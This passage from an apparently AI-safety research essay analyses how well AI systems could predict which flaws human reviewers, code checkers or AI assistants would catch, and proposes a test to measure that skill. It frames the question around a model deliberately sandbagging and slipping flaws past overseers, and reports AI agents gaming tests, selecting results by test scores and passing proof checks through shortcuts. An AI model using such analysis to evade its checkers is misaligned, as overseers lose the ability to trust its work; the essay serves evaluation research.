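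AI research systems also select results. Luo and colleagues gave the selection step of The AI Scientist-v2 five candidate projects and recorded which one it picked. Then they swapped the test scores so that the project with the strongest training and validation results had the weakest test result. Researchers use validation data to choose between versions of a model and are supposed to keep test data for a final check. Before the swap, the system picked the strongest project 82% of the time. After the swap, it picked that project 31.5% of the time and the weakest one, which now had the best test score, 49%.

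The system was choosing which project to report by looking at the test scores. A paper about that project would present its test score as an ordinary final result, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

A system can also choose benchmarks poorly without any strategy. Agent Laboratory, another system that Luo and colleagues studied, could choose its benchmarks from a list of twenty. In 82.4% of 945 runs, it chose the first four, however the list was ordered. As with The AI Scientist-v2's tendency to choose easy benchmarks, an overseer couldn't detect this pattern from a single plan, but could from a few dozen if they also had the list.

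### Code that reviewers and tests let through

Far fewer studies measure how often people catch errors in the scripts behind research papers than in manuscripts, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

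Braz and colleagues ran two larger experiments. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), they asked 146 people to review code that failed to check a user's input properly. Many who missed the flaw found it once the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still couldn't.

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked some of 150 participants to pay attention to security while reviewing code, which made them about eight times as likely to detect the flaw. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the code, brought no significant further improvement. The CONSORT tool seems to have succeeded where these checklists didn't because its job is different. A reader can use a checklist to see which paragraph should be in a report, but a reviewer looking for a flaw in code still has to work out what the code does.

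One sentence in the instructions about what to look for can lead a code reviewer to find a flaw they would otherwise miss. A forecast of what the reviewer will catch therefore needs to include those instructions.

Checkers can also miss errors in code that rarely runs, because the ordinary output gives them no reason to look at it. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly detected a smaller error, but the code for handling it, which runs only when something has gone wrong, was faulty. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

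People are unlikely to discover these flaws in normal use, but testing the right branch of the code would probably reveal them. In a research project, somebody who wasn't checking the code could come across a faulty branch the first time they ran it on a dataset with missing values.

Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined repairs that three AI tools had written for real software bugs and that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. When they ran the developers' full test suites, about 8% of the repairs failed. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the developers' own repair on some input. Not every difference is an error, but more than a quarter of the differing repairs they inspected by hand were certainly wrong.

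Even mathematical proofs can pass a computer check for the wrong reason. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a group of AI agents that worked on 71 tasks in Lean. On 34 of them, the agents passed the automatic check by using a shortcut in a definition that changed the statement's meaning, instead of proving the original statement.

In another case from *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a person reading a formal physics result noticed that it was trivially true because one of its definitions applied only to the zero function. Lean had accepted the proof, since it was valid for the statement as written.

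### Research by AI systems

The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone, but the improvement varied by type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Paper alone: flawed / sound projects flagged | With logs and code: flawed / sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
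| Misuse of metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged projects without a leak more often than projects with one. With logs and code as well, it flagged projects with a leak 61 percentage points more often than those without, the largest improvement of the four. An auditor can check for a leak directly in the code. For poor benchmark choices, the auditor flagged 42% of the sound projects even with logs and code, perhaps because the logs show which datasets a system chose but the auditor must still judge whether the choice was reasonable.

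An ordinary overseer given the same files would probably do worse than the auditor. Luo and colleagues told the auditor which type of flaw to look for and gave it rules for detecting it, and the code-review experiments suggest that such hints can make a large difference. They also inserted many of the leaks and metric problems by hand, which may have made them easier to spot than natural ones.

Other automated checkers had similar strengths and weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites verifiers that detected nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs but were worse at noticing where a paper didn't match its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

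Human overseers often can't get this evidence. The same survey cites a 2018 attempt to check 204 articles from the journal *Science*. The researchers asked the authors for the underlying data and code, but could reproduce only about one article in four.

Researchers can misjudge what their agents are doing even when they have the logs. Arcadia Impact's staff interrupted copies of their AI agents partway through long research runs and asked each one what it was working on. A language model then scored how well the answer and the agent's behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. In one run, the researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused, but the check-ins pointed to one that had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor's, another that was optimising directly for the hidden test score, and a third that had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in the hope of a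 lucky score.

In a later run, the researcher made the opposite mistake. The agents were supposed to gather evidence for a blog post, but most of them spent their time resubmitting almost the same text to get a better score. The researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed periods of real work. For example, one agent began collecting data from a web forum after a restart.

Arcadia Impact's explanation is that researchers who have a view of how a run went will ask their AI tools to search the logs for what they expect. That seems plausible, though it is based on a handful of runs. The check-ins also depend partly on the agents' own answers, which could be false.

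People reading AI-written text also rely on its appearance. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions. The evaluators tended to prefer long, well-organised answers and to treat many references as a sign of credibility, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. Asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist, one chatbot correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed other changes UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues considered the list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators objected to it.

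Oliveira and colleagues did not vary length and fluency separately, so they can't say how much either one lowers the catch rate. The evaluators were also judging everyday answers and didn't have to check every fact, so their task was very different from auditing an experiment. Still, they all knew the exercise was about finding problems with chatbots, and the questions in the last round were designed to produce errors.

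### How much does a catch depend on the checker?

Some of these patterns are stable enough to forecast. Biased randomisation was the most frequently reported error in all three *BMJ* papers, so someone who had seen the results for the first paper could have predicted the most reported error in the other two. Access to evidence strongly affects whether checkers catch certain types of flaw, as the results for leaks show. What checkers are asked to look for also affects what they find, at least in code review.

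Formal expertise is a poor guide to how well someone reviews research. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers to Subsequent Review Quality*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Most of the background factors they examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict review quality. Specific knowledge can help, as the word-embedding dataset illustrates, but a job title doesn't show whether a reviewer has it.

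Short training courses don't help reviewers much either. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues reported that two groups of trained *BMJ* reviewers found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for an untrained group. The advantage had gone six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found that training did not improve the quality of reviews.

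There is less evidence on how the time spent reviewing affects which errors are missed. Reviewers in that systematic review took just under two hours per review on average, but the planted-error trials did not give some reviewers two hours and others two days. Extra time would probably help, but how much and for which flaws is unknown.

Individual reviewers differ a lot. In the first *BMJ* paper, the number of major errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors independently, the standard deviation would be only

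$$\sqrt{9\times 0.287\times 0.713}\approx 1.36$$

and it would be smaller still if some errors were easier than others. One way to account for the extra spread is to suppose that each reviewer has a personal catch rate. Those rates would then need a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so it would be quite ordinary for one reviewer to catch 15% of the errors and another 45%. The 1998 experiment fits this picture. With identical reviewers and independent catches, at most 10% of them should have found none of the eight weaknesses, and the actual share was 16%.

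Because some errors are harder to catch than others, it is risky to treat several reviewers as independent chances to catch an error. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of catching any given error, three reviewers would catch it about 64% of the time. But the same 29% average could come from half the errors having a 50% catch rate and the other half 8%. Three reviewers would then catch only 55% of errors overall. Going from one reviewer to three would raise the catch rate from 50% to 88% for the easy errors, but only from 8% to 22% for the hard ones.

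Reviewers' overall verdicts vary too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites agreement figures of 0.34 and 0.17 on two scales where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures measure agreement about whole manuscripts, so reviewers who disagree about publication may still have found the same errors.

How well a person has reviewed before may be the best predictor of how many errors they will find. When 124 reviewers for one journal received the same fictitious manuscript, those whom editors had rated highly in the past reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. The correlation between past ratings and flaws reported was 0.53, so the ratings accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation between reviewers.

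## What would a model have to know about its checkers?

An editor who has kept ratings of past reviews can make a fair guess at which reviewers will find the most errors. A model that hands in research seldom has such a record, and often it doesn't know who will read the work at all. As before, let $p(f,o,c,b)$ be the chance that checker $c$ with budget $b$ notices flaw $f$ in output $o$. A model that is unsure about the checker and the budget has to average over the possibilities:

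$$\hat p(f,o)=\sum_{c,b}\Pr(c,b)\;p(f,o,c,b)$$

$\Pr(c,b)$ is the model's estimate of who will check, and with how much time, expertise, software and data. The other factor is its estimate of what such a person would notice, which depends heavily on knowing what people find hard. The model also has to express the result as a number, so a vague sense that a flaw is subtle isn't enough.

### Who will check, and what they will see

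A model can sometimes tell from its instructions who will check its work, or when. They may mention a colleague who will rerun the script, or a conference deadline. Often they include no such details, and someone may open the logs months later for an unrelated reason.

A wrong guess about this can ruin an otherwise good forecast. Suppose a reader who has only the paper would notice a certain flaw 0.1% of the time, and anyone who reads the code would notice it 60% of the time. If $q$ is the chance that somebody reads the code, the overall chance of a catch is

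$$0.001\,(1-q)+0.6\,q$$

If the penalty for getting caught is 99 times the gain from an unnoticed flaw, the chance of getting caught has to stay below 1%, so $q$ has to be below about 1.5%. The model would need to be almost certain that nobody will open the code. These numbers are invented, but access to logs and code made a large difference to the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested.

Information about the checker is also useless to a model that doesn't adjust to it. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 under ten different sets of instructions. When it was instructed to review as a domain expert, its scores averaged 1.36 points above the human reviewers' on a ten-point scale. The average gap was the same when it was instructed to review quickly, and it ranked the papers about equally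 well in both cases. Real experts and hurried reviewers presumably differ more in their scores and rankings.

Reviewers at this conference also state how confident they are in their reviews. The model's confidence scores had almost no correlation with theirs (−0.01 to 0.05). This is weak evidence about forecasting, though, because the model's job was to write a review in a given role, not to predict what a certain kind of reviewer would write. A model might do better at predicting.

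### What people find hard

Much of the evidence on this comes from exams, because testing organisations know how real candidates did on each question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from four exams. The models saw the correct answers, so they didn't have to solve the questions. The paper then calculated the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulty, which is 1 if a model puts the questions in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

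| Exam | Questions | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| All four | 4,183 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.28 is weak. If difficulty and the estimates both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation would pick the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.44, it would be right about 65% of the time.

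Stronger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 had the best result of any model on the medical exam, but on average it did worse than GPT-4.1 and the older GPT-4o. The models' estimates also agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and the advanced models tended to bunch their estimates at the easy end.

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. It compared how accurately models labelled 217 questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 labelled 53.5% correctly at its default setting, and 61.8% at the setting that minimises randomness in its answers. GPT-5.4 labelled 37.3% correctly, close to the 35.5% it would have scored by calling every question easy. Of the 65 hard questions, it labelled three as hard and 37 as easy.

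GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49.8% with minimal reasoning to 39.2% at the normal reasoning setting. ConvBERT, a far smaller language model, reached 60% to 63% after training on other questions from the same test. So the text of a question contains clues about its difficulty, but general ability isn't enough to detect them.

The two studies share three authors and appear to share most of their reading questions, so they are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues therefore add more evidence about newer models than about other kinds of question.

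### Why an easy problem is hard to judge

Exam designers often describe the chance that a person answers a question correctly with the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. Take one question with $\beta=-1$ and another with $\beta=1$. A student with $\theta=0$ gets the first right 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A model with $\theta=6$ gets them right 99.9% and 99.3% of the time. The second question is much harder for students, but the model could answer both correctly a hundred times in a row and learn nothing about the difference.

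Li and colleagues found that at least 90% of the models they tested could solve 70% of the third of medical exam questions that students found hardest. They also fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them. These estimates correlated with difficulty for people at only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT maths.

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Similarly, a model that knows the true size of the word-embedding dataset might assume that any reviewer would spot the hundredfold overstatement.

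A model could try to get around the problem by imagining a less able person. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical exam fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. Estimating difficulty from a student's point of view helped some models on some exams and hurt others. Averaging each model's estimates across roles was more reliable, raising the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, not to successful imitation of students.

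That may be too pessimistic about GPT-5. Wang and colleagues found that the weak-student role alone raised its accuracy from 37.7% to 49.0%, mainly because it stopped rating nearly everything as easy. But the same role barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy, so it doesn't help every model.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much better results from role-play in *Take Out Your Calculators*, which used 631 maths questions from a US national school assessment. They first asked ten open models directly what percentage of pupils would get each question right, and the answers had almost no relation to the real percentages. Then they had the models answer each question as 300 imaginary pupils, spread over four levels of ability, and counted the correct answers. These counts correlated with the real results at 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and the school grade. Combining three of the best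 models gave 0.75 to 0.82, though these figures are probably slightly too high because the researchers picked the three after seeing the results.

The models that were best at maths were not the best at this. Gemma 2 9B could solve 72% of the questions itself and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5 32B could solve 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. But being weaker at maths isn't enough, because Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% and did worse than both. A plausible reason these results differ from Li and colleagues' is that a model with real gaps in its maths makes some of the mistakes pupils make, while a stronger model has to invent them.

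Even the successful simulations were poor at predicting which wrong answers pupils would choose. The most popular wrong answer among the imaginary pupils matched the real one on 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 25% to 33% for a wrong option picked at random. A forecast about a reviewer may depend on this sort of detail, such as which assurance in a manuscript the reviewer will accept without checking.

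The most recent results are better. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used the 667 medical licensing questions that Li and colleagues used, plus 528 from the physician assistant exam. Claude Opus 5, asked only to rate each question, reached correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 on the questions held back for testing. A baseline that used only surface features, such as question length and the number of options, reached 0.23 and 0.10.

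GPT-5's correlation on the medical licensing questions was 0.36. Claude Opus 5's figure comes from only 201 of those questions, so the true correlation could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, and part of the improvement over GPT-5 may be luck.

Xiong and colleagues also found that models judged difficulty better by comparing two questions at a time than by rating each on a scale. The open model Gemma 4 31B picked the harder of two questions about 64% of the time, and more than 80% when the real gap in difficulty was very large. Combining its comparisons into a ranking gave a correlation of 0.42 on the first exam's training questions, compared with 0.35 for its direct ratings. This makes sense, because comparing two questions requires much less knowledge of the candidates' ability than rating one does.

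A model's uncertainty can help predict which questions humans find hard, even when its answers are correct. Xiong and colleagues ran 13 open models on the exams and recorded how much probability each gave to the right answer. For the best model on each exam, that probability correlated with human difficulty at 0.33 and 0.39, while scoring answers only as right or wrong gave 0.27 on both. The curse of knowledge is therefore only partial, at least for models that are still somewhat uncertain.

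Exam difficulty is only a proxy for what checkers miss. An exam candidate knows there is a question and that one of the options is right, while a reviewer has to notice, without any prompt, that there is something to question, often in a sentence that looks ordinary. Exam results are useful mainly because the correct outcome is known for thousands of questions and hundreds of people, which is rarely true of flaws in research.

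### Judgments about research

Peer-review scores are closer to the subject, but they are a proxy too, because a reviewer can give a paper a sensible score and still overlook a fatal error in its code. In most of these studies, the models wrote their own reviews instead of predicting other people's, so the results show how similar the models' judgments were to the human reviewers'.

Qin and colleagues tried ten sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.2, and its scores correlated with the average human score at between 0.32 and 0.42. SciBERT, a much smaller text model that they trained on thousands of past scores from the same conference, reached 0.61 on papers it hadn't seen. As with the exam questions, a modest model that learned from real human results did better than a far more capable one without them.

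Results from smaller samples vary widely. In *Paper Circle* (2026), open models predicted the scores of 50 ICLR papers, and the correlations with the actual scores were generally below 0.25. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also used 50 papers and found a correlation of 0.62 for one model and about zero for another. With 50 papers, chance can move a correlation by 0.2 or more, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between those two models.

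In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) looked at criticisms as well as scores. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR papers, of which 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as talks, which are more prestigious. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but only the human reviewers' scores distinguished talks from posters.

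The models criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often than people did, and heavy computation less often. A model that used its own review to predict a person's would sometimes predict the wrong complaints, even if it got the overall verdict right.

Models also have trouble recognising people's mistakes. *ReviewScore* (2025) tested whether models could tell which points in human reviews were misinformed. Five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa of 0.34 to 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Predicting a reviewer's mistakes before the review is written should be harder, because these models were given the finished review.

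### One expert rather than an average

Most of these correlations are with an average of several people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. Predicting an average person is easier than predicting one expert on one output, and for review scores it is possible to estimate by how much. If a forecast correlates with the average of $k$ reviewers at $r_{\text{avg}}$, and that average has reliability $R$, its correlation with one randomly chosen reviewer is about

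$$r_{\text{one}}=\frac{r_{\text{avg}}}{\sqrt{k-(k-1)R}}$$

Qin and colleagues report reliabilities from about 0.60 to 0.73 in different research areas, usually for scores averaged over three to five reviewers. With four reviewers and a reliability of $R=0.66$, SciBERT's correlation of 0.61 with the average score would fall to about 0.43 with a single reviewer's score. Even a perfect forecast of the reviewers' shared opinion would correlate with one reviewer's score at only about 0.57, because the rest of that score is particular to the reviewer.

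To do better, a model would need to know something about the individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this with "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to over 500 questions and asked to predict that person's answers to new ones. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal information.

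*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* also cites a more encouraging study that built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, those twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. People's stable opinions may be easier to predict than their reactions to something new, such as an unfamiliar paper.

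It might help if a model could identify which of its predictions are reliable. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system that answered survey questions in place of individual crowd workers only when its confidence was above 75%, which was about half the time. Those answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. If the workers' answers varied little, always guessing the usual answer could be about as accurate. A model predicting a reviewer's judgments would also rarely have hundreds of that reviewer's past answers to work from.

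### When the checker has an AI assistant

An overseer who uses an AI assistant is a different target. Let $a$ be the chance that the assistant flags a flaw, $u$ the chance that the overseer acts on the flag, and $h$ the chance that the overseer notices the flaw without one. The chance of a catch is

$$p=a\,u+(1-a)\,h$$

Suppose an overseer would notice 30% of flaws alone and acts on 90% of correct flags. With an assistant that flags 80% of flaws, the overseer catches 78% of them. If the assistant flags only 20%, the catch rate is 42%. But if the overseer relies on that assistant, reads less carefully and notices only 10% of unflagged flaws, the rate falls to 26%, which is worse than having no assistant. These figures are made up, but they show that a forecaster would have to predict both how well the assistant performs and how much the overseer trusts it.

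The choice of assistant matters a good deal. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,458 checking tasks. Each task was to decide whether an AI-written research report, or the record of an AI coding session, met one requirement. The best model on the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 94.7% accuracy, and the best on the coding records, GPT-5.4, averaged 89.4%. Both were close to the human annotators' accuracy before the final labels were settled.

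Yet the leading models made mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Independent errors would have overlapped by roughly 4% and 7%, so some cases are hard for more than one model. But if overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all errors made by either of two models, a second model would repeat only about 28% of the first one's mistakes on reports and 34% on coding records.

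A forecast that one assistant will miss a flaw is therefore a poor guide to whether another will. Some of the differences between assistants are systematic. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and tended to treat optional conditions as required, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was strict about facts and formatting. Someone who had learned an assistant's habits on one kind of work could easily be wrong about its habits on the other.

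How people use an assistant also affects how accurately it checks. When Peng and colleagues asked models to check four or five requirements at once on coding records, every model became less accurate, often by more than ten percentage points. The overseer may decide how many requirements to check at once, or switch to a newer assistant, after the output is finished, so the model that produced it may not know how it will be checked. Overseers who use assistants from several developers should be harder to predict for the same reason.

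### From a ranking to a probability

A model can roughly rank flaws by subtlety and still badly misjudge how often people catch them. GPT-5.4 labeled 57% of the hard questions easy, but its labels still had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true ones, so it could partly tell which questions were harder.

The overall level of a model's scores can be much easier to correct than their order. When Qin and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be as selective as an area chair, a senior reviewer who helps decide which papers to accept, its scores went from 1.46 to 0.20 points too high. But their rank correlation with the human scores only rose from 0.38 to 0.39. A model could make a similar correction if it had feedback on which flaws in its past work people had caught. Without that feedback, it would have no basis for choosing how much to adjust or in which direction.

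If models overestimate checkers as they overestimate students, they would predict checkers to catch more flaws than they do. A model that was deliberately underperforming would then be more cautious than necessary. This inference rests only on an analogy between students and checkers, and overseers would be unwise to rely on it.

Models are also poor at predicting which questions they will get wrong. Li and colleagues compared each model's difficulty estimates for questions it got wrong with its estimates for questions it got right. In pairs with one question of each kind, the average model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. A model that can't tell which problems it will fail has little basis for predicting which ones someone else will fail.

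Suppose reviewers catch 30% of flaws overall, and a model could separate caught flaws from missed ones as well as GPT-5 separated its own wrong answers from its right ones. If the model's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, reviewers would still catch about 12% of the flaws in the tenth it ranked least likely to be caught, and about 7% of those in the least likely hundredth. Both rates are well above the 1% threshold in the earlier example. The model could do better on a class of flaw that almost nobody catches, if it could identify that class.

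## How could the skill be measured?

Exam difficulty and review scores are only stand-ins for verifiability. In a direct test, evaluators would have people check research with known flaws, then compare the flaws they found with those a model predicted they would find. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of late 2026, though developers may have run one privately. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the company had no evaluation designed specifically to measure how well a model judges opportunities for covert action.

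The closest published method tests how well models predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve a programming task, then had them attempt it. As future work, they suggested asking for similar forecasts in tests where models try to get past a monitor. Much of their design would carry over to forecasts of whether human reviewers can verify an output.

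### A direct test

1. Evaluators collect research outputs with known flaws, and sound outputs of the same kinds.
2. They fix a checking budget, such as two hours with the paper and code and no AI assistant.
3. Several reviewers, who don't know which outputs are flawed, check each one separately and write down every problem they find.
4. The evaluators work out how often reviewers caught each flaw, and how often they raised false alarms about sound work.
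5. They show the model each flawed output, tell it what the flaw is, describe the reviewers and their budget, and ask for the probability that such a reviewer would notice.
6. They score the forecasts against what the reviewers did.

The model needs to be told about the flaw because a model that had deliberately weakened its own work would know where the weakness was. If the model weren't told, the test would partly measure how well it finds other people's mistakes.

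A test can use errors that experts add to research texts or errors that occurred naturally. For the benchmark *SciReview*, a specialist takes a research text written by an expert, adds a few natural-looking conceptual errors and explains why each is wrong. The rules exclude trivial lookup mistakes and errors that make the text incoherent. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) instead tested AI checkers on papers withdrawn from a preprint server. The errors in these papers are real, but most are known because somebody noticed them, so a test built only on such papers would probably overstate how well checkers perform. Using both kinds of error and reporting the results separately would be sensible.

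Sound outputs are hard to find, since the average published AI paper contains six or seven objective mistakes by the earlier estimate. One solution is to make two copies of each output, identical except that one contains a planted flaw, and show each reviewer only one copy. If 30% of reviewers criticise the relevant passage in the flawed copy and 20% criticise it in the other, the flaw accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the 30%.

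The evaluators must also decide what counts as noticing a flaw. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Those 16 count as noticing if mentioning the flaw is enough, but not if the reviewer must reject the patch. Human reviewers can also mention a serious flaw in passing and approve the work. The evaluators should use the same definition in their question to the model as in their scoring.

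Results also depend on how many findings a reviewer may report. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in a set of code changes, counting only its top five findings. A reviewer who could list fifty would catch more bugs but waste more of other people's time. False alarms need particular attention when reviewers have AI tools. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critics reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critics did alone.

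Blinding is rarely perfect. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a human review whose organisers removed model names and automated scores from the reviewers' material, but some responses still revealed which model had written them. Reviewers could also mark a case as unjudgeable. That option would be useful in a catch test too, since an overseer who admits they can't judge the work may pass it to somebody better qualified.

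Reviewers who know they are in an experiment about errors may also look harder than usual. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a similar effect in two AI reviewers, which detected 12.1% of errors in manuscripts when given an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the content. To get realistic catch rates, evaluators could mix the flawed outputs into reviewers' normal work, provided the reviewers agree in advance.

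If three reviewers each spent two hours on every output, a test with 200 flawed and 100 sound outputs would take 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The time required may be one reason nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Scoring the forecasts

*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank flaws that reviewers catch above flaws that they miss. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Pick one caught flaw and one missed flaw at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gave the caught flaw the higher probability, with a tie counting as half:

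$$\text{AUC}=\Pr(\hat p_{\text{caught}}>\hat p_{\text{missed}})+\tfrac12\Pr(\hat p_{\text{caught}}=\hat p_{\text{missed}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Calibration* is how closely the forecast probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, reviewers catch about 25% of the flaws to which it gives a 25% chance. The *Brier score* depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

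$$B=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the reviewer caught flaw $i$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

Suppose reviewers check 200 flawed outputs, one reviewer per output, and catch the flaw in 120. The model had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to catch the flaw in 40 of the outputs. They caught it in 10 of those 40 and in 110 of the other 160. The table compares three sets of forecasts for these results.

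| Forecasts | For the 40 | For the 160 | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every flaw | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Matched to the results | 25% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Too extreme | 5% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.65 |

To get the AUC, count the pairs. There are $120\times80=9{,}600$ ways to pair a caught flaw with a missed one. The model ranks the caught flaw higher in $110\times30=3{,}300$ of them and ties in another 5,800, so the AUC is

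$$\frac{3{,}300+\tfrac12\times5{,}800}{9{,}600}\approx0.65$$

The extreme forecasts rank the flaws just as well as the matched ones, but their Brier score is worse than that of a forecaster who says 60% every time. Splitting the score into parts shows why:

$$B=\text{uncertainty}-\text{resolution}+\text{miscalibration}$$

Uncertainty is the score of the flat forecast, 0.24. Resolution, the improvement from separating the two groups, is about 0.03 in both cases. Miscalibration is close to zero for the matched forecasts but about 0.06 for the extreme ones, which outweighs that improvement.

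Checking that the average forecast matches the average outcome isn't enough. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) examined 257 forecasts that models made about share prices. The average forecast was 49.1%, and the event happened 50.6% of the time. But the AUC was 0.346, so the models usually gave a higher probability to events that didn't happen than to events that did. The Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Calibration error, a popular measure that groups forecasts into bins, was also unreliable, rising from 0.079 with five bins to 0.211 with ten.

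With 200 independent checks, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.65 runs from about 0.59 to 0.70. If three reviewers check each of 200 outputs, the 600 results are not independent, because all three will notice an obvious flaw. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole outputs, each with all its reviews, as Aggarwal did with cases that several models had judged.

### Why a useful ranking may not be enough

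An AUC of 0.65 would be useful for deciding which papers need a second reviewer, but much less useful to a model that needed all its flaws to go unnoticed. In the example, reviewers caught 25% of the flaws the model rated least likely to be caught. If the model included 20 such flaws and reviewers caught them independently, the chance that all 20 would go unnoticed is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The 25% is uncertain because it comes from only 40 checks. But even at 14%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the chance would be only about 5%.

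For a 90% chance that all 20 escape, the catch rate would have to be about

$$1-0.9^{1/20}\approx0.5\%$$

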